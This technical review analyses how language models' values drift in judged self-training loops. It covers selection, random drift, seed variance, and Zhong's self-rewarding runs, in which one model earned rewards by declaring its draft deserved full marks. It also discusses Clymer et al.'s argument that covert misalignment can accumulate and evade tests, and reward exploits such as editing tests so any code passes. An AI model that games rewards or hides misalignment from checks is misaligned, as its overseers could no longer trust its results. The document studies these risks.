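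The R² is also less impressive than it looks, because the same scores determine both the agreement and which answers the loop keeps. A judge whose scores have nothing to do with gambling will still, by chance, score the gambling answers higher in some pools. In those pools, agreement will be positive and the judge will keep more gambling answers. If the scores are normally distributed and the pools are about equally varied, the product will account for about 60% of the variation in the differentials even for this judge.

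Real differences between judges would raise the figure further. An R² of 0.80 is therefore good evidence that a straight line approximates these pools adequately, but weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the judge's choices. A real prediction would require measuring agreement in an earlier round or on a separate set of answers.

The product can still fail because the project averages spread and agreement over all the prompts in a round. Suppose half the pools have a spread of 0.5 and an agreement of 0.6, and the other half have a spread of 0.1 and no agreement. The average product is 0.15, but multiplying the two averages gives only 0.09. The error would be largest when the judge's preferences are strongest in the pools that vary most.

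Using the same noisy score to choose an answer and to measure it can cause a different problem. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied loops in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and kept the rewrite that scored best on a small set of questions. Part of the winning rewrite's score was usually due to luck. With 16 questions, its true advantage over the average rewrite was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting.

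The gambling loops mostly avoid this problem, since an error by the judge doesn't change whether an answer takes the gamble. The coding loops are more exposed if the base model both judges the answers and scores the value. If it favours insecure answers and misclassifies a harmless one as insecure, it may keep that answer and also give it a high score, which would make the mean score of the kept answers too high.

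### Forecasting a whole run from its first round

The project's most ambitious forecast uses only first-round measurements. It holds the spread, the agreement and the make-up of the pool fixed, and applies the one-round rule repeatedly.

Suppose a policy starts at 0.50 and writes all its own candidates, with a spread of 0.4 and an agreement of 0.5. The forecast rises by 0.20 per round, to 0.70 and then 0.90, until it reaches the top of the scale. Now suppose half of each pool comes from a base model that gambles 30% of the time, with the same spread and agreement. In the first round the pool's mean is 0.40, and adding 0.20 moves the policy to 0.60. The next two values are 0.65 and 0.675, and the run levels off at 0.70. The source of the candidates can therefore determine where a run ends, even when the judge's preference stays the same.

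These forecasts missed the final value by 0.118 on average, compared with 0.431 for predicting no change. Their error grew from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead, while the error from predicting no change grew from 0.31 to 0.43.

An error of 0.31 after a single round means that much of the movement happened in that round. This helps the forecast, because it uses the judge's scores from the same round. A stricter test of the long-range forecast would start from the value after round one and measure how well the first-round measurements predict the remaining movement.

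The final values also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.370. Values distributed evenly between 0 and 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.29, so many runs must have finished far from the middle. A crude rule that predicts 1 whenever first-round agreement is positive and 0 whenever it is negative might therefore do well. If runs typically ended within 0.1 of the correct extreme, this rule would beat the project's forecast without using spread. The write-up doesn't report this comparison. The result still shows that the first round contains a lot of information about where a short run will end, though perhaps only its direction matters much.

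### Three sources of noise

The forecasts so far give a single number for each round. To estimate how far a run might stray from it, the project adds noise at three points:

- The measured value comes from a limited number of sampled answers.
- The judge's choices produce a selection differential that differs somewhat from spread times agreement.
- Training leaves the policy near the mean of the kept answers, but not exactly on it.

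Only unlucky choices by the judge and unlucky training steps contribute to random drift, because they change the policy that writes the next pool. An unlucky test makes the value look too high or too low in one round, but it doesn't change the policy, so the next round is unaffected.

Other research gives good reason to include training noise. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) starts from the Wright-Fisher model, a standard model in population genetics in which each generation is a random sample of the previous one. It notes that real networks do not copy exactly, because training adds approximation error, optimiser noise and the network's biases.

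The researcher set the size of each noise term from the residuals, the differences between what the simpler rules predicted and what happened. The simulated runs then looked much like the real ones:

| | Simulated runs | Real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Total change from round to round, per run | 0.709 | 0.648 |
| Changes of direction, per run | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| Standard deviation of final values | 0.387 | 0.370 |

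Part of this match was expected because noise sized from the errors in real runs should produce about the right amount of scatter. The number of changes in direction is a somewhat better test because it depends on the order of the movements as well as their size. But two models can match on all three averages and still differ on individual runs. Hu and Tang found this in their own loops. With 16 questions, their noise model predicted that the gains of first-round winners would be overstated by 9.0 points on average, and the true figure was 9.1. In one setting, however, it predicted 5.9 when the true figure was 1.9, and in another it predicted 7.0 when the true figure was 12.9.

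The simulations also give an 80% band for each run's final value. These bands contained 89% of the final values, so they were probably too wide. If the errors are roughly normal, they were about 25% wider than necessary. Coverage this high is more likely to be due to chance if there were few runs. Correct bands would contain the final values of at least 27 of 30 independent runs about 12% of the time, but at least 89 of 100 only about 1% of the time.

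The noise model may count some measurement error twice. The difference between the kept mean and the next measured value already includes the test's sampling error. If the researcher estimated the training noise from that difference and then added sampling error separately, the simulated runs would vary too much. The simulated runs do vary slightly more than the real ones on all three measures in the table.

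Even correctly sized bands would be wide. If the errors are normally distributed and average 0.118 in size, an 80% band would extend about 0.19 on either side of the forecast. A forecast of 0.60 would have a band from 0.41 to 0.79, which leaves it unclear whether the policy will gamble more often than not.

### When identical runs go in opposite directions

Most of the remaining forecast error came from changes in agreement during a run, as training changed the answers being judged. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, these changes were large enough to send some runs up and others down. Similarly, Zhong (2026) ran a small self-judging model 60 times in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, and all the runs ended up somewhat different.

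A forecast that keeps agreement at its first-round level can't predict such a split. Suppose agreement starts near zero in every run, so the forecast is that the value will barely move. In one run, the early gambling answers happen to be well written, and the policy learns to gamble in that style. The judge prefers that style, so agreement rises to 0.4, and with a spread of 0.5 the value climbs by 0.20 per round. In another run, the cautious answers happen to be the well-written ones, and the value falls.

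This makes it harder to divide drift between the judge and chance. Within each run, selection produced nearly all the movement, and the judge did prefer answers that moved in that direction. But the runs had the same judge and the same starting policy, so the difference between them was due to chance. It could therefore be correct to attribute a rise of 0.40 to selection when looking at a single run, and also correct to attribute much of that rise to random drift when comparing several runs.

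The noise model probably fits these runs poorly too. Four independent shocks, each typically 0.05 in size, partly cancel and together move the value by about 0.10, while a change in agreement that adds 0.05 in the same direction every round moves it by 0.20 over four rounds. The 80% bands could therefore be too wide for most conditions and too narrow for the ones in which agreement can go either way.

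*On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (2025) provides independent evidence that judges become less reliable as the answers change. It tested judges on mathematics, using three base models and three training methods. Judges trained on answers from weaker models struggled with answers from newer, stronger ones. These tests measured whether a judge can recognise a correct answer, and a judge's agreement with a value could change faster or slower than its accuracy. The obvious remedy for a forecast is to measure agreement again every few rounds. The one-round rule is unaffected because it doesn't depend on agreement staying constant.

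### Two attempts to change a run's course

If spread and agreement control the drift, changing either one should change where a run is heading. The researcher tried this once for each.

In the first attempt, the candidate answers had become so similar in the value they expressed that the judge had nothing to choose between, so the value did not move. Adding answers from the base model made the pool varied again, and the value began to move in the direction the judge preferred.

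Adding those answers also changes the pool's mean, which can shift the policy's value regardless of what the judge prefers. Suppose all six candidates gamble, and the researcher replaces three of them with cautious answers from the base model. The pool's mean value drops from 1 to 0.5, so training on two answers picked at random would lower the policy's value. To isolate the effect of selection, the experiment would need a second run with the same mixed pool and a random judge.

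The attempt suggests keeping a copy of the original model as a precaution, since a frozen base model can still supply answers that the current policy no longer produces. In the simulations in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, a population that adopts its own collapsed output as its new reference never recovers what it has lost, even if it later receives real data.

In the second attempt, a run had climbed close to the top of the gambling scale with the base model as its judge. The run reversed after the researcher replaced this judge with an oracle, a program that always preferred the least risky answers and therefore had an agreement of −1.

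A policy that gambles 95% of the time still gives the oracle some cautious answers to select, because about a quarter of its pools of six contain at least one. If the oracle always keeps any cautious answers available to it, transmission is perfect and all prompts behave alike, the share of gambles falls to 85% after one round, 58% after two and 12% after three. The fall speeds up as cautious answers become more common.

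This is the project's clearest evidence that the choice of judge can drive the value in either direction, because swapping the judge does not itself add new answers. But this is a single run, and the oracle is an extreme case because it looks only at risk, which no ordinary judge does. Replacing one language model judge with another would usually change agreement much less, perhaps no more than agreement shifts on its own during training.

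### Only one kind of update

All the loops used the same update, a short round of supervised fine-tuning on the selected answers. The one-round rule is most plausible for this method, since the policy learns to imitate the answers the judge kept.

The rule doesn't hold for every method. It would predict almost complete support for the favoured side after training on the one-sided preference pairs of Bhatia and colleagues, whether with DPO or PPO, but transmission there depended heavily on the method. For other updates, transmission would have to be measured, as the breeder's equation already allows.

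Predicting the effects of DPO may require examining the model's internal activity. Sun and colleagues used the preference data to predict how DPO would change the values of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, without running the training. They compared the model's internal activity on the training answers with internal directions for different values. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741, so the method was fairly good at identifying which values would rise or fall most. Rank correlation doesn't measure whether it predicted the size of the changes accurately. For reinforcement learning, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) tests a decomposition similar to the one in *Value dynamics*.

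## Repeated runs from the same starting model

A single run can't show whether the same value drift would happen again. Suppose a policy's gambling rate rises from 0.50 to 0.80, and a developer repeats the run nine times with the same starting model, prompts and judge. If all ten policies finish between 0.75 and 0.85, the rise is a predictable result of the setup. If they finish anywhere between 0.20 and 0.95, the first result was largely due to chance. The average change across the runs estimates the effect of the setup, and the spread of the final rates measures random drift.

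Researchers rarely compare repeated runs from the same starting model. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of where language models' cognitive biases come from, attributes this to the cost of fine-tuning large models several times.

### Where the chance comes from

Chance enters a judged loop in several places:

- The policy samples its answers, so two runs give the judge different pools from the first round on.
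- A prompted judge may sample its verdicts too, and can then prefer different answers when it sees the same pool twice. A reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time.
- The order of the training data matters, because each batch changes the model that learns from the next one.
- Some weights start at random values. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains small extra matrices, and the seed determines how some of these matrices start.
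- Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then gives slightly different results.

Developers can eliminate the differences between runs that hardware causes. *TDA-RL organisms*, a public set of training records, documents GRPO training of the small model Qwen3.5-2B with settings that force the hardware to repeat its calculations exactly. Replaying the 600 updates produced identical trained weights.

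Random seeds control different things in different studies. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trained models to find elements on a computer screen, the seed determined the sampled answers, the order of the prompts, and which 8,000 prompts each run used, so part of the variation between runs came from differences in training data. Variation between runs is comparable across two studies only if their seeds controlled the same things.

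### Subtracting measurement error

The measured end points vary more than the policies themselves because each measurement has its own error. If the errors are independent, the variance of the measured values is the policy variance plus the error variance. For example, ten runs might have measured gambling rates near one half with a standard deviation of 0.08, each estimated from 100 sampled answers. Sampling alone would give a standard deviation of 0.05. That leaves a policy variance of 0.08² − 0.05² = 0.0039, or a standard deviation of about 0.06. With only 50 answers per run, the same measured standard deviation would leave a policy standard deviation of about 0.04.

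Another option is greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so repeated tests give the same answers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used it while repeating one training recipe with new seeds. The variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that benchmark error bars usually describe. These repetitions are the paper's control for every comparison of recipes, because a gap between two recipes means little if two runs of the same recipe differ as much.

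Most of the studies below used three runs, which give only a rough estimate of how much the end points vary. If end points are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to more than six times the estimate with three runs, and from 0.8 to 1.3 times the estimate with 30.

### How much runs differ in practice

The closest thing to a measurement of random drift in a value comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained three models on survey questions to which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers, and varied the share of Democratic answers in the data from 0% to 100%. The measured value was the share of Democratic answers among the model's answers that matched either party's majority. They ran each condition with three seeds, which changed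 the data order, the initial LoRA weights and the answers sampled during GRPO. These are the typical standard deviations between seeds:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

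Runs on Llama and OLMo varied least when DPO was added after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO often varies more because the model samples new answers during training, and different answers earn different rewards. DPO uses the same preference pairs in every run. But DPO also pushed the value closer to 0 or 1 than GRPO did, which left less room for runs to differ. None of these runs used a learned judge or repeated a judged round many times, so the table shows only part of the random variation in a full loop.

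Safety can vary by similar amounts. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five models for each condition, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so the seed affected only the size of the increase.

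Accuracy usually varies less than this. *WinDOM* and three other studies repeated reinforcement learning with three seeds: *MLToolBench* (2026), which trained agents to develop machine learning models; *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), which used mathematics problems; and *QLPO* (2026), which tried to shorten reasoning models' answers.

| Study | What it measured | Scatter over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
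| *MLToolBench* | Success rate | Standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.0 points |
| *WinDOM* | Accuracy on three tests | Range of 0.4 to 0.9 points |
| *Bringing Value Models Back* | Average accuracy after GRPO | Range of 0.7 points |
| *QLPO* | Accuracy of two models after GRPO | Standard deviation of 0.5 and 0.7 points |
| *QLPO* | Answer length of the same two models | Standard deviation of 12% of the average length |

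The last two rows describe the same GRPO runs, but length varied much more between runs than accuracy did, relative to their averages. This is probably because the reward favoured correct answers in every run, while plain GRPO sets no target for length. A value that the judge doesn't score directly may behave more like length than accuracy, so I would not take the small scatter in accuracy as evidence that values are equally stable.

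An average can also hide differences between runs. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, includes two runs of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains on single answers labeled "good" or "bad" instead of on pairs of answers. The two runs differed by 2.5 points overall (47.8% and 50.3%) but by 6.5 points on questions with four events (35.0% and 41.5%). Two SimPO runs both scored 57.2% overall but differed by two points on the four-event questions. Similarly, a model's average stance over 11 political topics could be stable across runs while its stance on one of them depends on the seed.

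Whether variation between runs matters depends on the size of the effect. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used DPO to improve a model's descriptions of its own internal activity. Over five seeds, the score for capturing the gist rose by an average of 0.089, with a standard deviation of only 0.010, so almost any single run would have led to the right conclusion. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning, measuring how far the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. Here a single run could have been badly misleading. The three accuracy runs gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, while the three faithfulness runs gave values from +0.063 to +0.110. Each run's effect was statistically significant against that run's own controls, but this doesn't show whether the next run's effect will have the same sign.

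### Random drift with an indifferent judge

Over many rounds, small chance movements can add up. The simplest case is a judge with no preference between gambling and caution. Suppose the loop keeps M answers per round, the policy gambles with probability p on every prompt, and the updated policy copies the mix of the kept answers exactly. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that the simplest text model retrained on its own unfiltered output follows the same rule, which is the Wright-Fisher process from genetics:

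average of the next p = p

variance of the next p = p(1 − p)/M

With p = 0.5 and M = 100, the standard deviation is 0.05 per round. Choosing two of the six answers at random doesn't increase it, because the chosen answers have the same distribution as two answers sampled directly from the policy.

The policy doesn't return to 0.50 after a lucky round, since the next round starts from the new p. The scatter between runs therefore grows, and after t rounds its variance is

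p(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − 1/M)ᵗ]

where p is the original rate. For runs that start at one half and keep 100 answers per round, this gives:

| Rounds | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between runs | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

If a run ever reaches 0 or 1, it stays there, because no kept answer shows the other behaviour. *Structural Drift* (2010) calls these end points absorbing states. A standard approximation gives the average number of rounds until a run reaches either one:

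−2M × [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

That is about 139 rounds from one half and 65 rounds from 10%. Since the average rate never changes, a run that starts at 10% has a 90% chance of ending at 0 and a 10% chance of ending at 1. (Genetics textbooks often use 4N in place of 2M, because each of N individuals carries two copies of a gene. So 100 answers correspond to 50 individuals.)

Keeping more answers slows random drift. With 1,000 kept per round, the first step has a standard deviation of 0.016, and the average time to an end point is about 1,390 rounds. Weak transmission also slows drift. Riis lets new text replace only a fraction α of the old, which multiplies each step by α and the average time to an end point by 1/α². The same holds for a policy that moves only a fraction α of the way towards the kept answers. With 100 answers kept per round and α = 0.8, the first step has a standard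 deviation of 0.04, and the average time is about 217 rounds.

This process can reduce variety without anyone selecting against it. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) interprets the loss of diversity in language models that train on their own text as this kind of chance fixation. Rare behaviours are the most likely to disappear. If 1% of answers show a behaviour, 100 kept answers have a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. A real policy seldom gives a behaviour a probability of exactly zero, though, so it may return.

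Real training also adds a bias in one direction. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* compared trained neural networks with exact calculations and found that the networks behaved like the Wright-Fisher process plus a measurable bias. A bias of 0.02 per round would move every run by 0.20 in ten rounds, more than the 0.15 expected from chance.

Even random rewards can have a consistent effect. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, from the newsletter Interconnects, discusses runs with spurious rewards, including rewards unrelated to an answer's content. The share of answers that reasoned by writing code rose from about 65% to over 90%. The article points to the ratio between new and old probabilities in the update rule, which still shapes learning when rewards are random. Drift may therefore not be purely random even with a judge that favors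 no answer. Repeated runs can separate training bias from chance, because bias shifts the average across runs while chance makes individual runs differ.

### When early luck grows

After five rounds with 100 kept answers each, random drift alone should leave about two thirds of runs within 0.11 of their starting value. If instead half the runs have reached 0.9 and the other half 0.1, something must have amplified their early differences.

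A judge that changes with the policy can turn a small early difference between runs into a large one. In the earlier loop, where the judge picks one of two answers, suppose it picks the gambling answer from a mixed pair with a probability equal to the policy's current gambling rate. Both runs start at 0.50, where the judge has no preference, and chance moves one to 0.55 and the other to 0.45 in the first round. Even if chance plays no further part, the first run reaches 0.74 after four more rounds and 0.98 after seven, while the second falls to 0.26 and then 0.02, so the gap between them grows from 0.10 to 0.96.

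A fixed judge with a clear preference instead brings the runs closer together. If it picks the gambling answer nine times in ten in every round, the runs at 0.45 and 0.55 reach 0.94 and 0.97 after three rounds, so early chance differences hardly matter.

Li (2026) warns in *Co-RL* that models trained only on their own feedback can reinforce their existing biases and produce increasingly similar answers. In Li's alternative, several models train together and reward one another without sharing weights. Using different model families and sizes made their errors less alike, improved reasoning and kept behaviour more varied. These results fit the idea of a self-reinforcing judge, although the benchmarks measured reasoning, not values.

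However, a large spread between runs does not prove that the judge changed. In *Value dynamics*, runs with the same judge diverged because training changed the answers it was judging. In Geodesic's toy models, chance differences from early in training also grow when rewards are fixed and equal.

### A model that sets its own reward

The clearest example of this kind of divergence is an experiment Zhong published in October 2026. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B with GRPO for 600 steps on 2,400 prompts, using each prompt once. Most prompts were about the model itself, including its personality and possible feelings, and others posed moral dilemmas. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of four prompts, then chose a reward from 0 to 9 for each answer, without any criteria.

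Zhong ran 30 seeds with each of two rating questions. One asked what reward the model would give its response. The other told the model that it was undergoing reinforcement learning and could use the chance to shape itself. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models all differed somewhat. Some claimed human-like feelings, others expressed bliss or loyalty to the Party, and one produced strings of hyphenated words. Another earned high rewards by saying that its draft was complete and deserved full marks.

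Every 50 steps, Zhong tested the models on 62 separate prompts. The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, while trained models gave various identities, including Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China. The untrained model also always denied having feelings, being conscious or suffering. After training, many versions claimed to have feelings or be conscious, and a few claimed to be suffering.

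Some of these claims may mean little, because many trained models answered "yes" to almost any question. Zhong therefore plotted the results again without the models that said yes excessively. The remaining models' answers to different questions were largely consistent, which suggests that training had produced fairly stable personas. Zhong also tried to keep the model from learning to give high ratings by rewarding the rating reply only for containing a valid number. This removes the direct incentive, but training on the answers can still change how the model rates them.

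Random drift alone is a poor explanation for these results. Under the Wright-Fisher process, a behaviour that starts at 0.1% has only a 0.1% chance of spreading to all answers, and claims of feelings were too rare at the start to appear in the tests. Each run sampled 38,400 answers, so a behaviour that stayed at 0.1% would still appear about 38 times. But for it to become common in many runs, something would have to favour it.

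The early ratings left plenty of room for chance to affect training. Before training, in response to the simpler rating question, the model named a single number in only 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of those numbers were 9. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so small differences between such ratings can have a large effect. If 15 answers receive a 9 and one receives an 8, the 8 is rescaled to −3.9 and each 9 to +0.26. Training then pushes hard against the answer rated 8, even if the model chose that number by chance. The same update can change how the model rates similar answers later.

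The experiment is more informative about self-judging than about training with a fixed external judge, which would give the same answer the same score in all 60 runs, however much the policies had changed. With self-judging, an answer that claims feelings could earn a 9 in one run and a 4 in another, so the runs may end up optimizing for different goals.

Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project and did not test the effect of most design choices. A useful comparison would repeat the runs with a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. If the results varied just as widely, the changing judge would not be the main cause of the variation. The figure of 60 different outcomes also depends on how large a difference must be to count, since any two trained models will differ in some respect. It can't be compared directly with the figures of Liu and colleagues because it is not a standard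 deviation of a measured value.

### Could random drift lead to misalignment?

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025), in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, consider whether random changes could eventually make AI systems dangerous. Their hypothesis is that a system that starts out aligned, meaning that it follows its developers' specification, will generally become misaligned after enough modifications. They think this could happen even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed, unreliable tests. The argument has four steps:

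1. Alignment requires a very specific arrangement of a system's weights and memory, so random changes tend to damage it.
2. Developers test their systems, and correct or remove those that they find to be misaligned.
3. Corrected systems can become misaligned again, while systems whose misalignment escapes the tests remain. Hidden misalignment therefore becomes more common.
4. A fixed test becomes less useful the more developers select with it, as happens when a policy learns to exploit a fixed reward model. Selection against misalignment can therefore run out, while random changes continue.

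If this is right, developers must either reduce the random changes or improve their tests faster than misalignment learns to evade them.

Clymer and colleagues themselves raise the serious objection that a system that is misaligned but passes every test is also a very specific arrangement. It is therefore unclear why random changes would lead from alignment to hidden misalignment more often than back. Pure random drift would not explain this difference, because it leaves the average over many runs unchanged.

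Their possible answer is a counting argument with three claims: there are far more ways to be covertly misaligned than to be aligned, training can move a system from one group to the other without passing through versions that perform noticeably worse, and after many steps systems tend to end up in the larger group wherever they started. For example, suppose 1% of aligned systems become covertly misaligned in each round, and 0.1% of covertly misaligned systems become aligned again. After 100 rounds, 61% of an initially aligned population would be misaligned, and the share would eventually settle at 91%. If the two rates were equal, it would settle at 50%.

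Clymer and colleagues knew of no direct tests of these claims. They cite findings that fine-tuning on harmless data can remove safety training, and that training against lie detectors makes the detectors less effective. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero's written reasoning appears mostly benign, even though the model received no training to be harmless or honest. Most known misalignment also looks like a persona from the pretraining data or a behaviour that reinforcement learning rewarded, rather than a goal that a model reached by accident.

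One reader objected that random damage to fine-tuning would usually return a model towards its original text-predicting behaviour. The reader said this might make the model incoherent but wouldn't give it a coherent harmful goal. Zhong's model that wrote hyphenated word salad is an example of such incoherence. The reader also argued that harmful behaviour caused by rewards for completing tasks results from selection and shouldn't count as drift.

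Even if the hypothesis is true, the process might be too slow to matter. Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents that differed in how easily they became misaligned and in whether tests could detect the misalignment. The simulation replaced each detected agent with an aligned one that inherited its traits from the current population. This removed many of the agents that changed quickly, so alignment fell only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If it fell by five points between steps 10 and 100, it would fall by about five more between steps 100 and 1,000. But when few of the original agents were very stable, much more misalignment built up before the process slowed.

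Their second simulation followed one model with four parameters, two of which controlled the detector's bias and noise. Training rewarded the model for being rated as aligned by the detector. A noisy detector sometimes reported misalignment in a perfectly aligned model, so training made the detector less sensitive, and small random pushes towards misalignment could then accumulate undetected. When weakening the detector was also penalised, alignment no longer fell to zero. Training changes the detector here, much as it changes the ratings in Zhong's runs. Training the policy doesn't alter a separate, fixed judge, though such a judge can still be fooled.

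Clymer and colleagues expect future systems to be better at hiding misalignment and to change faster because of longer training and long-term memory. But they also note that many people keep roughly the same values for years, and that AI systems could do much of the work of finding and correcting misalignment. They conclude that the hypothesis will probably prove inaccurate or not be a problem, though they still consider it a real possibility.

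They also fine-tuned two models on ordinary instructions and tested whether the models became more willing to break the law to preserve themselves or gain power. Llama-3-70B-Instruct barely changed, while GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so. They could not explain the reversal or the difference between the models. Repeating both runs with several seeds would show whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

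## Trait changes measured in reinforcement learning runs

Zhong repeated a training run 60 times with a small model. Most developers couldn't do this at production scale, but they can save copies of the model during a run, called checkpoints, and measure how common a behaviour is in each one. These measurements show when the behaviour spread, and the rewards given during the run may help explain why.

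In many large runs, a program rather than a learned judge scores some or all of the answers. The program might run the model's code against tests or check the model's solution to a maths problem against the known answer. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Traits such as honesty or a willingness to gamble can still spread if the answers that show them pass more often, even though the program doesn't score those traits directly.

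### A trait's advantage under the reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts that training strengthens a pattern of thinking to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected, and that patterns that were more likely at the start are also more likely at the end. This is plausible but qualitative, so two people can accept it and still disagree about whether a particular run will make a model dishonest.

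Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed Trait Selection Decomposition to try to quantify the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They verified it on a range of reinforcement learning pipelines and models. They want to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can remove those pressures.

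The simplest measure of pressure on a trait is its advantage, which is the average reward of rollouts with the trait minus the average reward of rollouts without it. A rollout is a complete attempt at a task, including any reasoning and tool use. For example, if a coding agent writes its own tests in 20% of its rollouts, and 60% of those rollouts pass the automatic check compared with 50% of the others, writing tests has an advantage of 0.10. For a yes-or-no trait that appears in a fraction p of rollouts, multiplying the advantage by p(1 − p) gives the covariance between trait and reward, as in the Price equation.

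The comparison must be between rollouts on the same task. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% pass rate, and half are hard, with a 10% pass rate. The agent adds a joke in 3% of its rollouts on easy tasks and 1% on hard ones, and the jokes don't affect whether it passes. Across all tasks, rollouts with a joke pass 70% of the time and the others about 50%, so joking appears to have an advantage of 0.20. GRPO compares each rollout only with others on the same task, so it would give joking no advantage on average.

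A pass/fail check also limits how much selection can increase a trait. Under the exact KL-penalised update described earlier, increasing the pressure eventually leaves only the passing rollouts, in their original proportions. On each task, the odds of the trait can therefore grow only by the ratio of the pass rate with the trait to the pass rate without it. For the agent that writes tests, this ratio is 60/50 = 1.2, so the share of rollouts with the habit can rise only from 20% to 23%.

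The ratio can be much larger for an exploit, such as editing the tests so that any code passes. If the agent tries this in 0.1% of its rollouts and it always works, the exploit's share can rise only to about 0.13% on tasks where honest attempts pass 80% of the time, but to 9% on tasks where they pass 1% of the time. Exploits therefore gain the most on very hard tasks, even when the same program checks every task.

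A learned judge can push a trait past this limit. If the judge gives bold answers an extra point, that bonus remains even after all the answers are correct, whereas an automatic check stops distinguishing between answers once they all pass. Repeated rounds with a reset reference can then make nearly every answer bold.

Real training can also exceed the limit, because the policy doesn't just choose among fixed answers. *Select and Improve* (2026) distinguishes selecting a strategy the model already has from improving a strategy. In its experiments, improvement sometimes mattered less than selection. Reinforcement learning could also route different problems to different strategies from the pretraining data. An agent might learn to write tests for every large program and never for a small one, and its average rate of writing tests would not show either change.

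### Forecasting a behaviour before the run

If the starting rate and the advantage largely determine how a trait changes, a developer could measure both before training and forecast the change. Such a forecast would be most useful for very large runs, like the one that Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes.

Beam is an open-weight model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active at a time. Its large reinforcement learning run produced over 100 million rollouts in four weeks. The training covered software engineering, mathematics and competitive coding, where automatic checks are often possible, and professional knowledge work, where they are harder to write. Reflection AI's training system also ran judges, so Beam's training does not fit neatly into either the category of automatically checked rewards or that of judge-based rewards.

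The simplest forecast from the starting rate and the advantage is a straight line in log-odds:

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + c × advantage × amount of training

The constant c depends on the training method, and a developer can estimate it from earlier runs. Suppose a behaviour starts at 2% with an advantage of 0.05, and c times the amount of training is 60. The log-odds rise by 0.05 × 60 = 3, so the forecast is 29%. With an advantage of 0.10, the forecast is 89%, so a modest error in the advantage can change the forecast from an occasional behaviour to a dominant one.

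That error is hard to avoid when a behaviour is rare. A behaviour with a rate of 2% appears about 20 times in 1,000 rollouts. If about half of those 20 rollouts pass, the standard error of their pass rate is 11 points, more than twice the 5-point advantage in the example. Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 2,500 rollouts with the behaviour, or 125,000 rollouts overall. Beam's run produced that many roughly every 50 minutes, so a run of this size could measure the advantage early in training with little extra work. The result would no longer be a forecast made before training, but there would still be weeks left to change the reward.

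Labelling errors also matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of rollouts, and a classifier flags all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. The measured rate is then 1.1%, eleven times too high. Only about 9% of the flagged rollouts really show the behaviour, so the measured advantage would be about 9% of the true one. A forecast from these figures would start too high and rise too slowly, so it could end near the right value by accident.

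The straight line also holds only if the advantage stays constant. With automatic checks, the advantage often shrinks, because an agent that improves overall has less to gain from any one habit. In the first example, if the advantage fell steadily from 0.05 to zero over the run, the behaviour would finish at 8% instead of 29%. With a learned judge, the advantage can also grow as training changes the answers, as it did for agreement in some of the *Value dynamics* runs. Measuring the starting rate more precisely would not correct either error.

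A forecast that is correct for a training run may still be wrong for the released model. Reflection AI trained separate expert models and merged them by on-policy distillation, in which the merged model generates text and learns from the probabilities the experts assign to it. If one expert showed a behaviour in half its rollouts and the others never showed it, the behaviour's rate in the merged model would depend on which expert taught which prompts and how well the behaviour transferred.

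### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Some traits, such as reward-seeking, could help on almost every task. A reward-seeking model thinks about what the scoring process rewards and acts accordingly. A model can also earn high rewards without doing this. In the extreme case, it could memorise a good action for every training task.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the hypothesis that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training includes a wider variety of environments (types of task together with their scoring).

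The toy model sorts rollouts into those that use reward-seeking reasoning and those that don't. Let p be the share that do, s their success rate, and l the success rate of the others, which use skills specific to the task. A simple policy-gradient version has three equations:

change in log-odds of p = a × p(1 − p) × (s − l)

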